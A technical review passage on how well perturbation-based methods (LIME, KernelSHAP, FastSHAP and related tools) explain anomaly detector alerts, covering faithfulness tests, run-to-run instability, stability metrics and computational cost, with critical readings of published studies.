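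In a record with $x_1=0.35$ and $x_2=0.24$, suppose the anomaly changes $x_5$ from 0.59 to 0.90. The first network reconstructs $x_5$ as 0.59, an error of 0.31. The reversed network computes $x_1$ as $0.90-0.24=0.66$, so it has the same error at $x_1$, which the anomaly did not change. Its raw errors would therefore point an operator to the wrong feature. KernelSHAP should attribute the reconstructed $x_1$ to $x_5$ and $x_2$, so its explanation would include the altered feature.

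Antwarg and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the badly reconstructed features and the features that explained them together formed the set $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_5$. KernelSHAP failed on 7 of the 5,000 anomalies, each time by missing one feature, and on none with a larger background set. In a linear network like this, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the background average. A feature close to that average has a Shapley value near zero even though the network uses it, which may explain the seven failures.

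In the next test, an autoencoder learned its own weights from records of 22 binary features, two of which depended on others through a logical AND or OR. The explanations again matched the expected sets for every anomaly. These tests show that KernelSHAP can recover simple relationships from an autoencoder. But the expected set contains all the features in the broken relationship, so a perfect match doesn't identify which feature was wrong.

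*Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, a 2024 Ben-Gurion University study in the journal *AI*, uses digital circuits, which contain more complicated relationships. The researchers made four faulty versions of each of four standard circuits with 5 to 14 inputs, reversing the output of one logic gate in each version. They counted a combination of inputs as an anomaly if the faulty circuit's output differed from the original's.

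An algorithm finds the correct explanation by working backwards from the wrong output. At each gate it flips the incoming signals, first one at a time, then in groups, and follows those that change the gate's output until it reaches the circuit's inputs. Suppose the last gate outputs 0 only when both of its incoming signals are 1, and it currently receives 0 and 1. Flipping the 0 changes the output and flipping the 1 doesn't, so the algorithm follows only the signal that was 0.

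KernelSHAP and Sampling SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling without a regression, both ranked the correct inputs significantly higher than LIME did. The two SHAP methods did not differ significantly from each other. On the smallest circuit, R-precision, the share of the $R$ correct inputs that a method ranks in its top $R$, was 0.803 for KernelSHAP and 0.787 for Sampling SHAP. Both scored lower on the larger circuits, and LIME did particularly badly on the largest. LIME's explanations also worsened significantly more than those of the SHAP methods when the researchers added up to six irrelevant inputs.

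The test may have put LIME at a disadvantage. According to the paper, LIME altered features by drawing values from a normal distribution, while SHAP copied values from stored rows. The circuits' inputs can only be 0 or 1, and the detector was a lookup table used in place of an autoencoder. The table had no entry for a value such as 0.37, and the paper doesn't explain what the detector returned if LIME submitted one. It would be fairer to test a version of LIME that switches each input between 0 and 1.

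Sampling error is unlikely to explain why KernelSHAP scored only 0.803. Without the irrelevant inputs, the smallest circuit has only seven columns, including its outputs, so KernelSHAP can score all 128 coalitions. The shortfall more likely comes from different definitions of importance. The algorithm considers flips of the observed signals, while Shapley values average over stored rows. For an OR gate with inputs 1 and 0, only the first input counts as correct, because flipping the second changes nothing. If all four input combinations are equally common in the background set, the Shapley values are 0.375 and −0.125. The ranking is right, but the second input still gets a nonzero value, and in a larger circuit such values could change the ranking.

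The reference answers are also open to dispute. The algorithm tests one gate at a time, so it can include an input that reaches the output by two routes, even if the effects of flipping that input cancel out. KernelSHAP could then lose points for correctly giving that input no credit.

### Attention and KernelSHAP on network traffic

Transformers have another built-in source of explanations, their attention weights, which determine how much each time step draws on the others. *Intrinsic and Post-Hoc Explainability for Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Denzel, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared these weights with KernelSHAP on an Anomaly Transformer. This detector scores each time step by combining its reconstruction error with a comparison between ordinary attention and a bell-shaped attention curve that favours neighbouring steps and whose width the network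 learns. Anomalous steps tend to relate mainly to their neighbours, which narrows the curve and raises the score.

The test data was network traffic with 114 features, split into windows of 20 steps. In one window with a port scan at steps 13 to 15, the curve narrowed clearly at step 13. Denzel and colleagues report that about half of the network's attention heads, its parallel attention calculations, showed such a peak at anomalous events. This timing information comes from the calculation that produces the score, so it should be faithful. KernelSHAP's totals per time step also matched the labelled times well, so they could locate the attack too.

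Attention highlighted packet rates and the number of packets per bulk transfer, while KernelSHAP highlighted the variability of the time between packets, certain connection flags and the total payload. Denzel and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal and recommend using both methods, arguing that attention reflects which inputs the network weighted and KernelSHAP reflects which features raised the score.

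Their attention-based feature ranking is hard to interpret that way. It adds up each feature's values over the window, weighted by the attention on each step, and the weights are the same for every feature. A feature therefore ranks high if its values are large at the steps with the most attention, even if the network doesn't use it. KernelSHAP at least measures how the score changes when a feature's values change.

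The labels in this dataset mark when an attack took place, not which features it affected, so they can't settle the disagreement. In the raw data for the port scan, the total time between packets jumped and the number of packets per bulk transfer fell. The attention list includes packets per bulk transfer, and KernelSHAP's list includes a feature closely related to the total time between packets. Denzel and colleagues compared the methods on representative windows and left numerical tests of faithfulness to future work. A deletion test would show which list's features have more influence on the score.

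## Why repeated explanations of the same alert differ

LIME and KernelSHAP can rank the units of one alert differently from run to run, usually because both methods draw coalitions at random. Explanations can also change for other reasons, and some of those changes are correct. For instance, a faithful explanation should change after an engineer retrains the detector. Varying one source of change while holding the rest fixed shows how much it contributes.

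| Source of change | How to measure it separately |
|---|---|
| Random coalitions | Explain one alert several times with different random seeds |
| Background set | Draw new stored windows but score the same coalitions |
| Kernel width or segmentation | Change one setting, using enough coalitions that repeated runs agree |
| Retraining | Train the detector several times and explain the same window |
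| Window slide | Explain consecutive windows and compare the change with that between repeated runs on one window |

The background set can matter even when coalitions are not sampled. In the tank example, sensor A falsely reads 10 and sensor B correctly reads 4. There are only four coalitions, so the Shapley values are exact. If the only stored window has both sensors at 4, A gets 36 points and B gets 0. If it has both at 8, A gets 12 and B gets 24. Software that picked one of these two windows at random would rank B, the healthy sensor, first in half its runs. Using both windows gives the average, 24 for A and 12 for B.

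Kernel width and segmentation usually stay the same unless somebody changes the settings, but they can have a large effect on the explanation. In the fraud example, the password change gets between 3 and 12 points depending on the kernel width.

Retraining can change what a detector relies on without changing its accuracy. If two level sensors measure the same tank, for example, the network may rely on one sensor before retraining and the other afterwards. Knab and colleagues list the underlying model among the sources of LIME's instability, and note that a user who sees explanations change can't tell whether the explainer or the model caused the change.

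The data also changes slightly when the window slides. A reading in the fourth row of one SWaT window is in the third row of the next, so a comparison should match readings by clock time. Some movement in the attributions is correct, such as the shift towards the earliest seconds that ShaTS showed as an attack left the window.

### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure compares the sets of top-ranked units from two runs. The Jaccard similarity of sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of units in both divided by the number in either:

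$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two lists of five sensors that share three have seven different sensors between them, so their similarity is $3/7\approx0.43$.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed the variable stability index (VSI) in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. For any number of runs, the VSI divides the number of units shared by each pair of runs by the list length $p$, then averages the results over all pairs. The two lists above would score $3/5=0.6$. A companion index uses confidence intervals to test whether a unit's coefficients agree across runs.

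The Jaccard similarity and the VSI ignore the order of the list and the size of the attributions. The relative standard deviation, which Bento and colleagues used for TimeSHAP, measures how much the size varies between runs. A sensor that gets 3, 4 and 5 points in three runs has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a relative standard deviation of 0.25. The measures can disagree, because two sensors with attributions of 4.0 and 4.1 points may swap places in almost every run even if both values are nearly constant.

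A VSI means little without the length of the lists, because longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 5 out of 44 devices have an expected VSI of $5/44\approx0.11$, while two random lists of 40 have one of 0.91.

### How random coalitions miss a pattern

Suppose a detector's score jumps only when $k$ particular units are all present. A coalition that keeps each unit with probability one half contains all $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. When $k = 2$, about 250 of 1,000 coalitions contain both units, and this count typically varies by about 5% between runs. When $k = 10$, the probability is $1/1{,}024$, so on average about one of 1,000 coalitions contains all ten units. About 38% of runs have no such coalition, 37% have one, and the rest have more.

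If none of the coalitions sampled in a run contains the pattern, they all have the same score and LIME gives every unit a coefficient of zero. If only one contains it, the fit depends on that single high score. Each irrelevant unit has an even chance of being on in that coalition, and the regression can barely distinguish the ones that are on from the units in the pattern. With 44 units, ten of which matter, about 17 irrelevant units would get nearly the same coefficient as those ten. A top-ten list would contain about four of the right units, and the irrelevant ones would change in the next run.

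Longer sequences make this worse because they add irrelevant units and coefficients to estimate. If each cell is a unit, a pattern that lasts longer also has a larger $k$. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients for images settle as the sample grows, but the number of samples in their guarantee increases with at least the seventh power of the number of units, so doubling the units multiplies the number of samples by more than 128. That number is an upper bound, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

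KernelSHAP's emphasis on very small and very large coalitions partly helps, because a nearly full coalition is likely to contain the whole pattern. If the software draws coalition sizes in proportion to their total Shapley weight, the probability that a coalition contains all $k$ of the pattern's units works out to

$$\frac{H_{m-1}-H_{k-1}}{2H_{m-1}},\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n.$$

For ten units out of 44, this is about 17%, compared with 0.1% for uniform draws. LIME's distance weights don't have the same effect because LIME applies them after the draw, so they can't add coalitions that the draw missed.

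This helps only partly because the regression also needs coalitions that lack one of the pattern's ten units and keep the other nine. In 1,000 draws, each of the ten would be the missing one in about 13 coalitions if the alert has 44 units, and in about 8 if it has 690 cells. Most of these coalitions also lack units outside the pattern, and with 690 cells the regression has to estimate 690 coefficients from the same 1,000 scores.

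### Two studies of business processes

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, tested the stability of explanations on event logs from a manufacturer, a hospital and a loan process. They trained XGBoost models to predict how each case would end, explained each case ten times, and compared the ten highest-ranked features. On their chance-corrected measure, identical lists score 1 and random lists score about 0.

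LIME became less stable as the input grew longer. On the loan log, its stability score was 0.57 when the input was summaries such as event counts, and 0.24 when every position in the sequence had its own columns. On the hospital log, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.33. SHAP scored 1.00 throughout.

SHAP's perfect score probably doesn't carry over to deep networks. Each explanation took less than a second, which suggests that the researchers used the version of SHAP for decision trees. That version computes Shapley values without drawing random coalitions, so repeated runs on the same alert give the same explanation.

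In a later study, *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) used KernelSHAP and compared explanations of XGBoost and a fully connected neural network on 22 datasets. They explained ten cases from each dataset with ten random seeds. For each run, they added events in order of importance until they had enough to determine the prediction, then computed the VSI of the resulting event lists.

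The rank correlation between LIME's stability and average case length was −0.66 for the neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. For the neural network, it was fairly stable on seven of the other ten, with a VSI between 0.78 and 1.00, but not on the other three. The table shows those three, along with one easy log and the log with the longest cases.

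| Log | Kinds of event | LIME: VSI | LIME: share of events listed | KernelSHAP: VSI | KernelSHAP: share of events listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines | 10 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| BPIC15, log 4 | 319 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| BPIC15, log 1 | 380 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| BPIC15, log 2 | 396 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| BPIC11, second labelling | 251 | 0.28 | 0.24 | out of memory | out of memory |

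LIME's lists overlapped much more than KernelSHAP's on the three BPIC15 logs, but they contained 76% to 89% of all events, and random lists of that length would overlap about as much. KernelSHAP's lists were short and overlapped somewhat more than random lists would. On the log with the longest cases, LIME's lists were also short, and their VSI of 0.28 was close to the 0.24 expected from random selection. The correlation of −0.66 therefore partly reflects differences in list length, though the result for the longest cases is still poor.

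Yaacov and colleagues' own method scored between 0.70 and 1.00 for the neural network when the lists contained at most a third of the events. Every run compares the case with the entire training set and adds only 100 randomly generated sequences, so most of the evidence stays the same.

### An LSTM and an autoencoder

In *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain an LSTM, a network that reads events in order. The LSTM predicts sepsis from 24 hourly records of 25 measurements, and they treated each of the 600 values as a separate feature. They ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients, with 1,000 altered inputs per run. The average Jaccard similarity of the top five features was 0.26 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second. The top-ranked feature was the same in only 37% of pairs of runs for the first patient and 31% for the second.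 For a random forest with 30 features, the same number of altered inputs gave a top-five similarity of 0.59.

Jacob and colleagues measured consistency on the Exathlon data with an autoencoder that took 19 features. They drew several subsamples from one anomaly, explained each, and pooled the features that the explanations named. If $p_j$ is the share of these mentions that went to feature $j$, the consistency score is the entropy

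$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j,$$

which is lower when the explanations keep naming the same features. Dividing $2^H$ by the average length of an explanation gives a normalised score of 1 if all the explanations are identical.

LIME averaged 3.34 on the first score and 2.60 on the normalised one, with about four features per explanation. Picking four of the 19 features at random for each of five subsamples would give a normalised score of about 3.0, so LIME was only a little more consistent than random choice. In one example, where a streaming job had stopped receiving input, no feature appeared in all five LIME explanations, and the average Jaccard similarity between them was 0.16.

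This test combines the effects of random coalitions and small changes in the data, because the subsamples differed. Two other methods, EXstream and MacroBase, had normalised scores of 1.42 and 1.39 on the same test. Both compare the anomalous period with the normal period before it and never query the detector, so their consistency is no evidence that they describe what the detector computes.

### Choosing a background set similar to the alert

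Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, tried to make explanations more consistent by choosing a separate background set for each alert. Their detectors forecast a building's energy use from the previous 48 hours of consumption, weather and calendar data. For each alert, the researchers selected the 100 most similar training windows, giving more weight to features that mattered for forecasting. They compared the resulting explanations with those produced using randomly chosen windows.

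Variability fell by an average of 38% across five buildings and five explanation methods, with reductions of 32% to 70% for KernelSHAP and 4% to 48% for LIME. But Noorchenarboo and Grolinger defined variability as the standard deviation of the attributions across different anomalies, not across repeated explanations of one alert. By this measure, a method that gave every anomaly the same explanation would have zero variability, even though different anomalies may well have different causes.

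Part of the reduction may also come from the attributions themselves being smaller. SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the forecast for the alert and the average forecast for the background set. Background windows similar to the alert tend to have similar forecasts, so this difference shrinks, and the attributions and their spread shrink with it. The relative standard deviation would have corrected for this.

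Selecting the most similar windows as the background removes one random choice, so two explanations of the same alert would use the same background set. But it also changes what the alert is compared with, which can change the feature ranking. For one alert, the month ranked among the most important features with random windows, but consumption and weather ranked highest with similar ones. Windows from the same time of year share the month, so the month can't account for a difference between them.

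### Remedies and their costs

Scoring more coalitions is the most direct remedy. Sampling error falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many model runs. LIME would need 102,400 uniformly drawn coalitions for the ten-unit pattern to appear about 100 times. Even a large sample may not be enough. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows an image for which two LIME runs with 16,384 samples each had a Jaccard similarity below 0.4.

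Tan and colleagues attribute this instability to a narrow kernel, whose tiny weights let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. Using Euclidean distance, they calculate that a coalition lacking half of 20 units has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. With cosine distance, the image software's default, the same coalition has a weight of about 0.5, so such tiny weights are unlikely to be the main cause of instability there.

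GLIME-Binomial makes explanations more stable by drawing coalitions close to the alert instead of drawing them uniformly and weighting them afterwards. It estimates the same explanation as LIME with the kernel from the GLIME paper, but needs fewer samples. At a kernel width of 1, it keeps each unit with probability 0.73, so about 44 of 1,000 coalitions would contain the whole ten-unit pattern.

Zhou and colleagues' Stabilized-LIME, which is unrelated to the S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues, decides during the run how many samples it needs. LIME's Lasso step adds units one at a time, each time choosing the unit that correlates most strongly with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Stabilized-LIME tests whether the leading unit would probably still beat the runner-up in a new sample. If the test statistic is $Z$ and the chosen confidence level requires $Z_\alpha$, it increases the sample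 size from $n$ to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z}\right)^2$$

and starts again. With $Z=0.5$ and a required value of 1.645, 1,000 samples become about 10,800.

On the sepsis network, this raised the average Jaccard similarity to between 0.78 and 1.00 but required up to 100,000 samples per explanation. The limit is necessary because more sampling never separates two equally important units. In the fraud example, the password change and the login are interchangeable, so without a limit the rule would keep drawing samples to rank them even though they are tied.

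An alternative is to report the uncertainty, as BayesLIME does by giving an interval for each of the surrogate's coefficients. An operator can then see when two sensors are too close to rank. The intervals don't account for a poor choice of background set or kernel width, and they can be misleading after an unlucky sample. If all 1,000 coalitions miss the ten-unit pattern, their scores are identical, and an interval based on the spread of those scores would be very narrow around zero, which is the wrong value.

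Pooling several short runs is simpler. Velmurugan and colleagues found no pattern linking stability and faithfulness. They suggest this was because they tested the features that appeared most often across ten explanations. Pooling takes as many model runs as the separate explanations combined.

Widening the kernel also makes LIME more stable, because more of the sampled coalitions then get meaningful weight in the fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanations while still fitting the detector adequately near the alert, as measured by $R^2$. However, if two alerts are explained with different widths, the explanations may not be comparable.

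### Stable but wrong

Fixing the random seed requires no extra computation and makes repeated explanations identical, but only by repeating the same sampling error. For the ten-unit pattern with 1,000 coalitions, about 38% of seeds would give every unit a score of zero, and an operator who fixed one of those seeds would get that useless result every time. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing an explanation in an audit, but testing the explanation's stability requires several seeds.

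A fixed background set can also produce the same wrong explanation every time. If the software always used the stored window with both tank sensors at 8, it would rank the healthy sensor first in every run, and sampling more coalitions would not change the ranking.

GLIME-Binomial can fail in a similar way if the kernel is very narrow. At a width of 0.25, it keeps each unit with a probability of about 0.9999999. For an alert with 20 units, 1,000 draws would almost certainly all be copies of the unaltered alert, and a ridge regression on them would give every unit the same coefficient. The explanation would then be the same on every run, but it would not show which units matter.

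Deterministic versions of LIME avoid random sampling. Visani and colleagues describe one by Zafar and Khan that uses clusters of training data as the neighbourhood of the input, and warn that it may approximate the model badly where there are few training points. An anomaly detector's alerts are usually in such regions, because they tend to lie far from the normal data. If the training set contains only normal windows, the nearest ones all have low scores, and a surrogate fitted to them would mostly describe small differences among normal windows.

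Developers can also deliberately build models that respond differently to altered inputs, so that perturbation-based explanations are misleading even when they are stable.

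## The cost of explaining alerts as they arrive

A detector that scores a window every second needs one model run per second, but KernelSHAP can need more than a million runs to explain one window. If the explanation takes an hour and the attack lasts minutes, the operator gets it too late. Computation time therefore limits which methods and settings an engineer can use on a live stream.

### Counting model runs

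KernelSHAP fills the removed units of each coalition with readings from every stored window in turn and averages the scores. The number of model runs is therefore the number of coalitions times the number of stored windows. With the SHAP software's default of 2,048 coalitions plus two per unit, a SWaT window with 690 cells and a background set of 500 windows needs

$$(2\times690+2{,}048)\times500=3{,}428\times500=1{,}714{,}000$$

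model runs for one alert. The detector itself would take nearly 20 days to make that many runs at one window a second.

Grouping the cells into 44 devices still leaves a default of 2,136 coalitions and 1,068,000 runs, because 2,048 of those coalitions are a constant that doesn't depend on the number of units. But each unit now has about 49 coalitions instead of five, so an engineer can lower the number of coalitions and still get usable estimates. Grouping by the plant's six stages leaves 64 coalitions. Scoring all of them takes 32,000 runs and gives exact Shapley values for that background set.

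A smaller background set also reduces the number of runs proportionally. A single average window would need only 3,428 runs, but it has the drawbacks of any fixed replacement value. Alternatively, each coalition can use one randomly drawn stored window instead of all 500. Each score is then noisier, but without feature selection KernelSHAP's estimates stay the same on average, because they are weighted sums of the scores. The 1,714,000 runs would then cover about 500 times as many coalitions.

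Explaining an autoencoder one feature at a time, as Antwarg and colleagues do, doesn't have to multiply the number of runs, because each run returns all the reconstructed features. The software can score the altered windows once, save the outputs, and fit a separate regression for each feature. *XAInomaly*, by Basaran and Dressler, gives a procedure for alerts in mobile networks that computes a separate KernelSHAP explanation for each badly reconstructed feature. For five features and the SWaT settings above, starting each explanation from scratch would take 8,570,000 runs, most of them unnecessary.

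LIME normally makes one altered window per coalition, so with the image software's default of 1,000 coalitions it needs 1,000 runs. KernelSHAP needs about 1,700 times as many in the SWaT example. Most of the difference comes from how the two methods replace values, since LIME would also need 500 runs per coalition if it averaged over 500 stored windows. But 1,000 scores are too few to estimate 690 coefficients reliably, and Stabilized-LIME needed up to 100,000 samples to get stable rankings from a sepsis network.

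### Batches and memory

The altered windows don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can score many of them at once. If a detector takes 1 millisecond for a single window and 5 milliseconds for a batch of 1,000, scoring the 1,714,000 windows takes about 29 minutes one by one and under 9 seconds in batches. Batching also speeds up recurrent networks, which have to process the steps of a window in order but can process each step for every window in the batch together.

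Batching stops helping once the processor is fully occupied, and the altered windows have to fit in memory. At four bytes per number, the 1,714,000 altered windows need 4.7 gigabytes. For a 60-second window with 4,140 cells, the default setting produces 5,164,000 altered windows, each six times as large, which need about 86 gigabytes. Memory use grows this quickly because a longer window increases both the number of coalitions and the size of each altered window. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on more than half of Yaacov and colleagues' business-process datasets.

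Software can avoid the memory problem by building one batch at a time and keeping only the scores, which take up a few megabytes. The number of model runs stays the same.

### Delay and throughput

Delay is how long an alert waits for its explanation, and throughput is how many explanations the system finishes in a given time. In quiet periods only delay matters. If an explanation takes 5 seconds and alerts are minutes apart, the operator waits 5 seconds for each explanation.

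Attacks rarely produce only one alert, though. The attack that falsified LIT301 lasted seven minutes, and a detector that scored every second and flagged every window would raise 420 alerts. At 5 seconds each, the explanations would take 35 minutes, and the last would be ready 28 minutes after the attack ended.

Measures that improve throughput can lengthen the delay. A server that collects 32 alerts before explaining them together uses its processor efficiently, but if one alert arrives each second, the first waits 31 seconds before work on it begins. Published timings often give only an average per explanation, which may describe throughput on a large batch instead of the delay for one alert.

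### Why exact values are out of reach

More efficient software can't eliminate all the computing time, because exact Shapley values are hard to compute for most neural networks. The values add up to the alert's score minus the score of the empty coalition. If random readings replace every unit, the empty coalition's score is the detector's average output. Anyone who could compute all the Shapley values quickly could therefore subtract their total from the alert's score to get that average, which is itself hard to compute.

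Suppose a detector reads $m$ events, each independently present or absent with probability one half, and returns 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. Its average output multiplied by $2^m$ is the number of possible histories that raise an alert. For a neural network, counting these histories is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a general logical formula. No efficient method for that problem is known, and probably none exists.

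Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values and computing the model's average output are essentially equally hard. Both are feasible for linear regression and decision trees, but not in general for logistic regression or neural networks.

This argument doesn't apply when each input has one fixed replacement value, because computing the empty coalition's score then takes a single model run. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues proved that computing exact SHAP values is still intractable in that case for recurrent networks that use the common ReLU activation.

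These worst-case results rule out a fast general method for computing exact values for every cell of every recurrent detector. Exact values may still be feasible for six plant stages, and estimates may still be good for a detector that is nearly additive around an alert.

### Measured times

Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, 2021) timed explanations of single card transactions, each with 24 features, on a server with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The table gives seconds per explanation, rounded to one decimal place, for LIME and for SHAP with three background set sizes.

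| Model | LIME | SHAP, 600 rows | SHAP, 1,000 rows | SHAP, 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4.4 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 33.8 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 221.7 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 5.2 | 120.0 | 193.3 | 241.8 |
| Autoencoder | not reported | 9.3 | 14.7 | 73.9 |

For the two networks, SHAP's time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the background set, as expected from the run count. LIME took 4.4 to 5.2 seconds for the three models with a reported time, even though SHAP took 19 times as long on the boosted trees as on the neural network with 600 rows. So most of LIME's time probably went into preparing samples and other work outside the model.

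Psychoula and colleagues conclude that LIME is much faster than SHAP. This holds for the tree ensembles, but for the neural network the difference is under 2 seconds when SHAP uses 600 rows. They also find large discrepancies between LIME's explanations and the model's predictions, which they attribute to how LIME alters categorical features. They name SHAP with 600 rows as one of the best compromises.

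Mishra and colleagues measured the time to explain one SWaT window of 50 steps on an RTX A6000 card. KernelSHAP took 18.7 seconds, ShaTS 21.8 and their own conditional method about 22. On MSDS, which has only ten variables, all three took 0.40 to 0.48 seconds. The times are surprisingly similar, since the conditional method should need only 153 altered windows to rank SWaT's 51 devices. Something other than model runs probably took up most of the time, perhaps the search for similar normal windows, but Mishra and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

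The order of the methods also contradicts the earlier timing test by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, in which ShaTS was much faster than KernelSHAP on long windows. Mishra and colleagues may have run KernelSHAP with fewer coalitions, which would make it faster.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues audited intrusion detectors and found that explanations of a neural network took milliseconds. The second column gives the time for the versions that obey protocol rules.

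| Method | Standard version (ms) | Rule-obeying version (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.2 | 1,690.6 |
| SHAP | 65.1 | 828.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 54.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 |

More realistic replacements made LIME 18 times slower and SHAP 13 times slower. For XGBoost, SHAP's running time rose from 0.1 milliseconds to almost 2 seconds, probably because this change required KernelSHAP instead of the fast version for trees. DeepLIFT's time of 0.01 milliseconds is so short that it may be an average over a large batch.

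LIME took about 4.4 seconds to explain a neural network in the fraud study and 0.09 seconds here, a 48-fold difference. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report their hardware or software versions, and warn that others would need both to compare results across systems. An engineer can use these tables to compare methods within one study, but has to measure the actual delay on their own detector and machine.

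### Choosing coalitions more carefully

A better choice of coalitions gives a more accurate estimate from the same number of runs. Covert and Lee recommend paired sampling, in which the software draws each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other units. In the fraud example, the three shares must total 14. If KernelSHAP sampled only the password change, which scores 0, the best-fitting share for that event would be 0. If it sampled only the login with the transfer, which together score 2, the password change would get the remaining 12. Sampling both coalitions gives 6, which is closer to the true value of 4.

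The SHAP software already draws coalitions in pairs, so its normal performance includes this saving. Leverage SHAP, by Musco and Witter, also changes how often it draws each size of coalition. Leverage measures how much one data point can influence a regression. In the regression behind KernelSHAP, all coalitions of the same size have the same leverage, and the total leverage is the same for every size. Leverage SHAP therefore gives every size an equal chance, whereas sampling by the Shapley weights favours very small and very large coalitions.

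Musco and Witter prove that an accurate estimate for $m$ units needs only a number of coalitions proportional to $m\log m$. Their guarantee is weaker when strong interactions make an additive surrogate fit the detector poorly. For 690 cells, $m\log m$ is about 4,500 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, compared with the default of 3,428 coalitions. Better sampling is useful because it requires no access to the network's internals and doesn't change what the explanation means, but an engineer still has to score thousands of coalitions.

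### Training a network to explain

FastSHAP moves most of the work to a training phase before any alerts arrive. It trains a second neural network, the explainer, which takes a window as input and outputs all the Shapley values in one pass. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, describe its training objective, which in the notation used here is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Big[\Big(v_x(z)-v_x(\mathbf{0})-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Phi_j(x)\,z_j\Big)^2\Big].$$

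Here $x$ is a training window, $z$ a random coalition, $v_x(z)$ the detector's score for that coalition, and $\Phi_j(x)$ the explainer's output for unit $j$. FastSHAP also adjusts the outputs so that they sum to the correct total. It uses KernelSHAP's regression but has a network produce the coefficients, so what the explainer learns from one window can improve its estimates for similar ones.

Training the explainer can take fewer detector runs than it saves over the first few alerts. If an engineer trains it on 100,000 windows, with 32 coalitions per window and one random replacement per coalition, training takes 3.2 million runs, fewer than KernelSHAP needs for two alerts in the SWaT example. Averaging each coalition over 500 stored windows instead would raise this to 1.6 billion runs, about as many as KernelSHAP needs for 930 alerts.

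The explainer is trained on one detector's scores, so after an engineer retrains the detector, the explainer keeps producing plausible lists for the old version until someone retrains it too. The explainer also learns any faults in the scores, including those from a poorly chosen background set. Stiller and colleagues note that FastSHAP needs inputs of a fixed shape. A ten-second SWaT window meets this requirement, but bank histories of different lengths would need padding or another kind of explainer.

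A longer article by Basaran and Dressler, also called *XAInomaly*, tests a variant called fastSHAP-C on an autoencoder that looks for abnormal traffic in a mobile network. The detector has 20 input features, and the researchers trained and tested on 10,000 records of signal strength, signal quality and similar measurements. They report these run times:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 320.4 |
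| FastSHAP | 48.0 |
| fastSHAP-C, older autoencoder | 33.6 |
| fastSHAP-C, newer autoencoder | 22.1 |

Their headline improvement of 34% is the difference between the last two rows, so it comes from changing the detector, not the explanation method. They also don't state how many records these times cover. A single pass through a small network should take far less than a second, so 22 seconds presumably covers many records. The average would be 2.2 milliseconds per record if it covered all 10,000, but more than a second if it covered 20.

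fastSHAP-C had a smaller advantage in another of the article's experiments. On a desktop-class processor with the newer autoencoder, an hour of profiling took 10.1 seconds with ordinary SHAP and 5.8 seconds with fastSHAP-C. Six hours took 37.3 seconds with ordinary SHAP and 11.2 seconds with fastSHAP-C.

fastSHAP-C also reports a confidence score, which is better when lower. The published algorithm calculates it as the average gap between the detector's score for a coalition and the explainer's prediction of it, which is a useful check of fit. Elsewhere in the article, the formula compares only the full input's score with the sum of its attributions. The adjustment to the total makes that gap equal to the empty coalition's score whatever the individual shares are, so this second formula can't reveal a wrong ranking.

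The explainer's top-ranked feature matched KernelSHAP's and FastSHAP's in more than 80% of cases. Basaran and Dressler warn that the explainer may be less accurate on highly atypical inputs, and suggest using KernelSHAP for especially suspicious ones. Most of an anomaly detector's alerts are on atypical inputs, because it is designed to flag them. About a quarter of the records in this dataset were anomalies, so the explainer could learn from many examples of them. An explainer trained almost entirely on normal windows might do much worse on alerts.

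### A model that explains its own predictions

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a Transformer that produces an explanation together with each prediction. It is trained on 256,000 artificial datasets and takes a table of labelled examples as input along with the rows to classify, so a new task needs no further training. For each row to classify, it outputs a base value and one contribution per feature, which sum to the prediction. A second training objective compares the summed contributions of a random subset of features with the model's output when the remaining features take their values from other rows.

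On 14 small datasets, KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 rows, or about 12 seconds per row. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds, or about 1.2 milliseconds per row. A few slow datasets raise KernelSHAP's average: its times ranged from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour, with a median of about 114 seconds. Sena and Azevedo therefore also report the geometric mean speed-up, which is 1,364 times.

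The contributions matched KernelSHAP's closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Without the second objective, $R^2$ was only 0.18, although the contributions still added up to the prediction. This confirms on real data that a correct sum is weak evidence that the individual contributions are correct.

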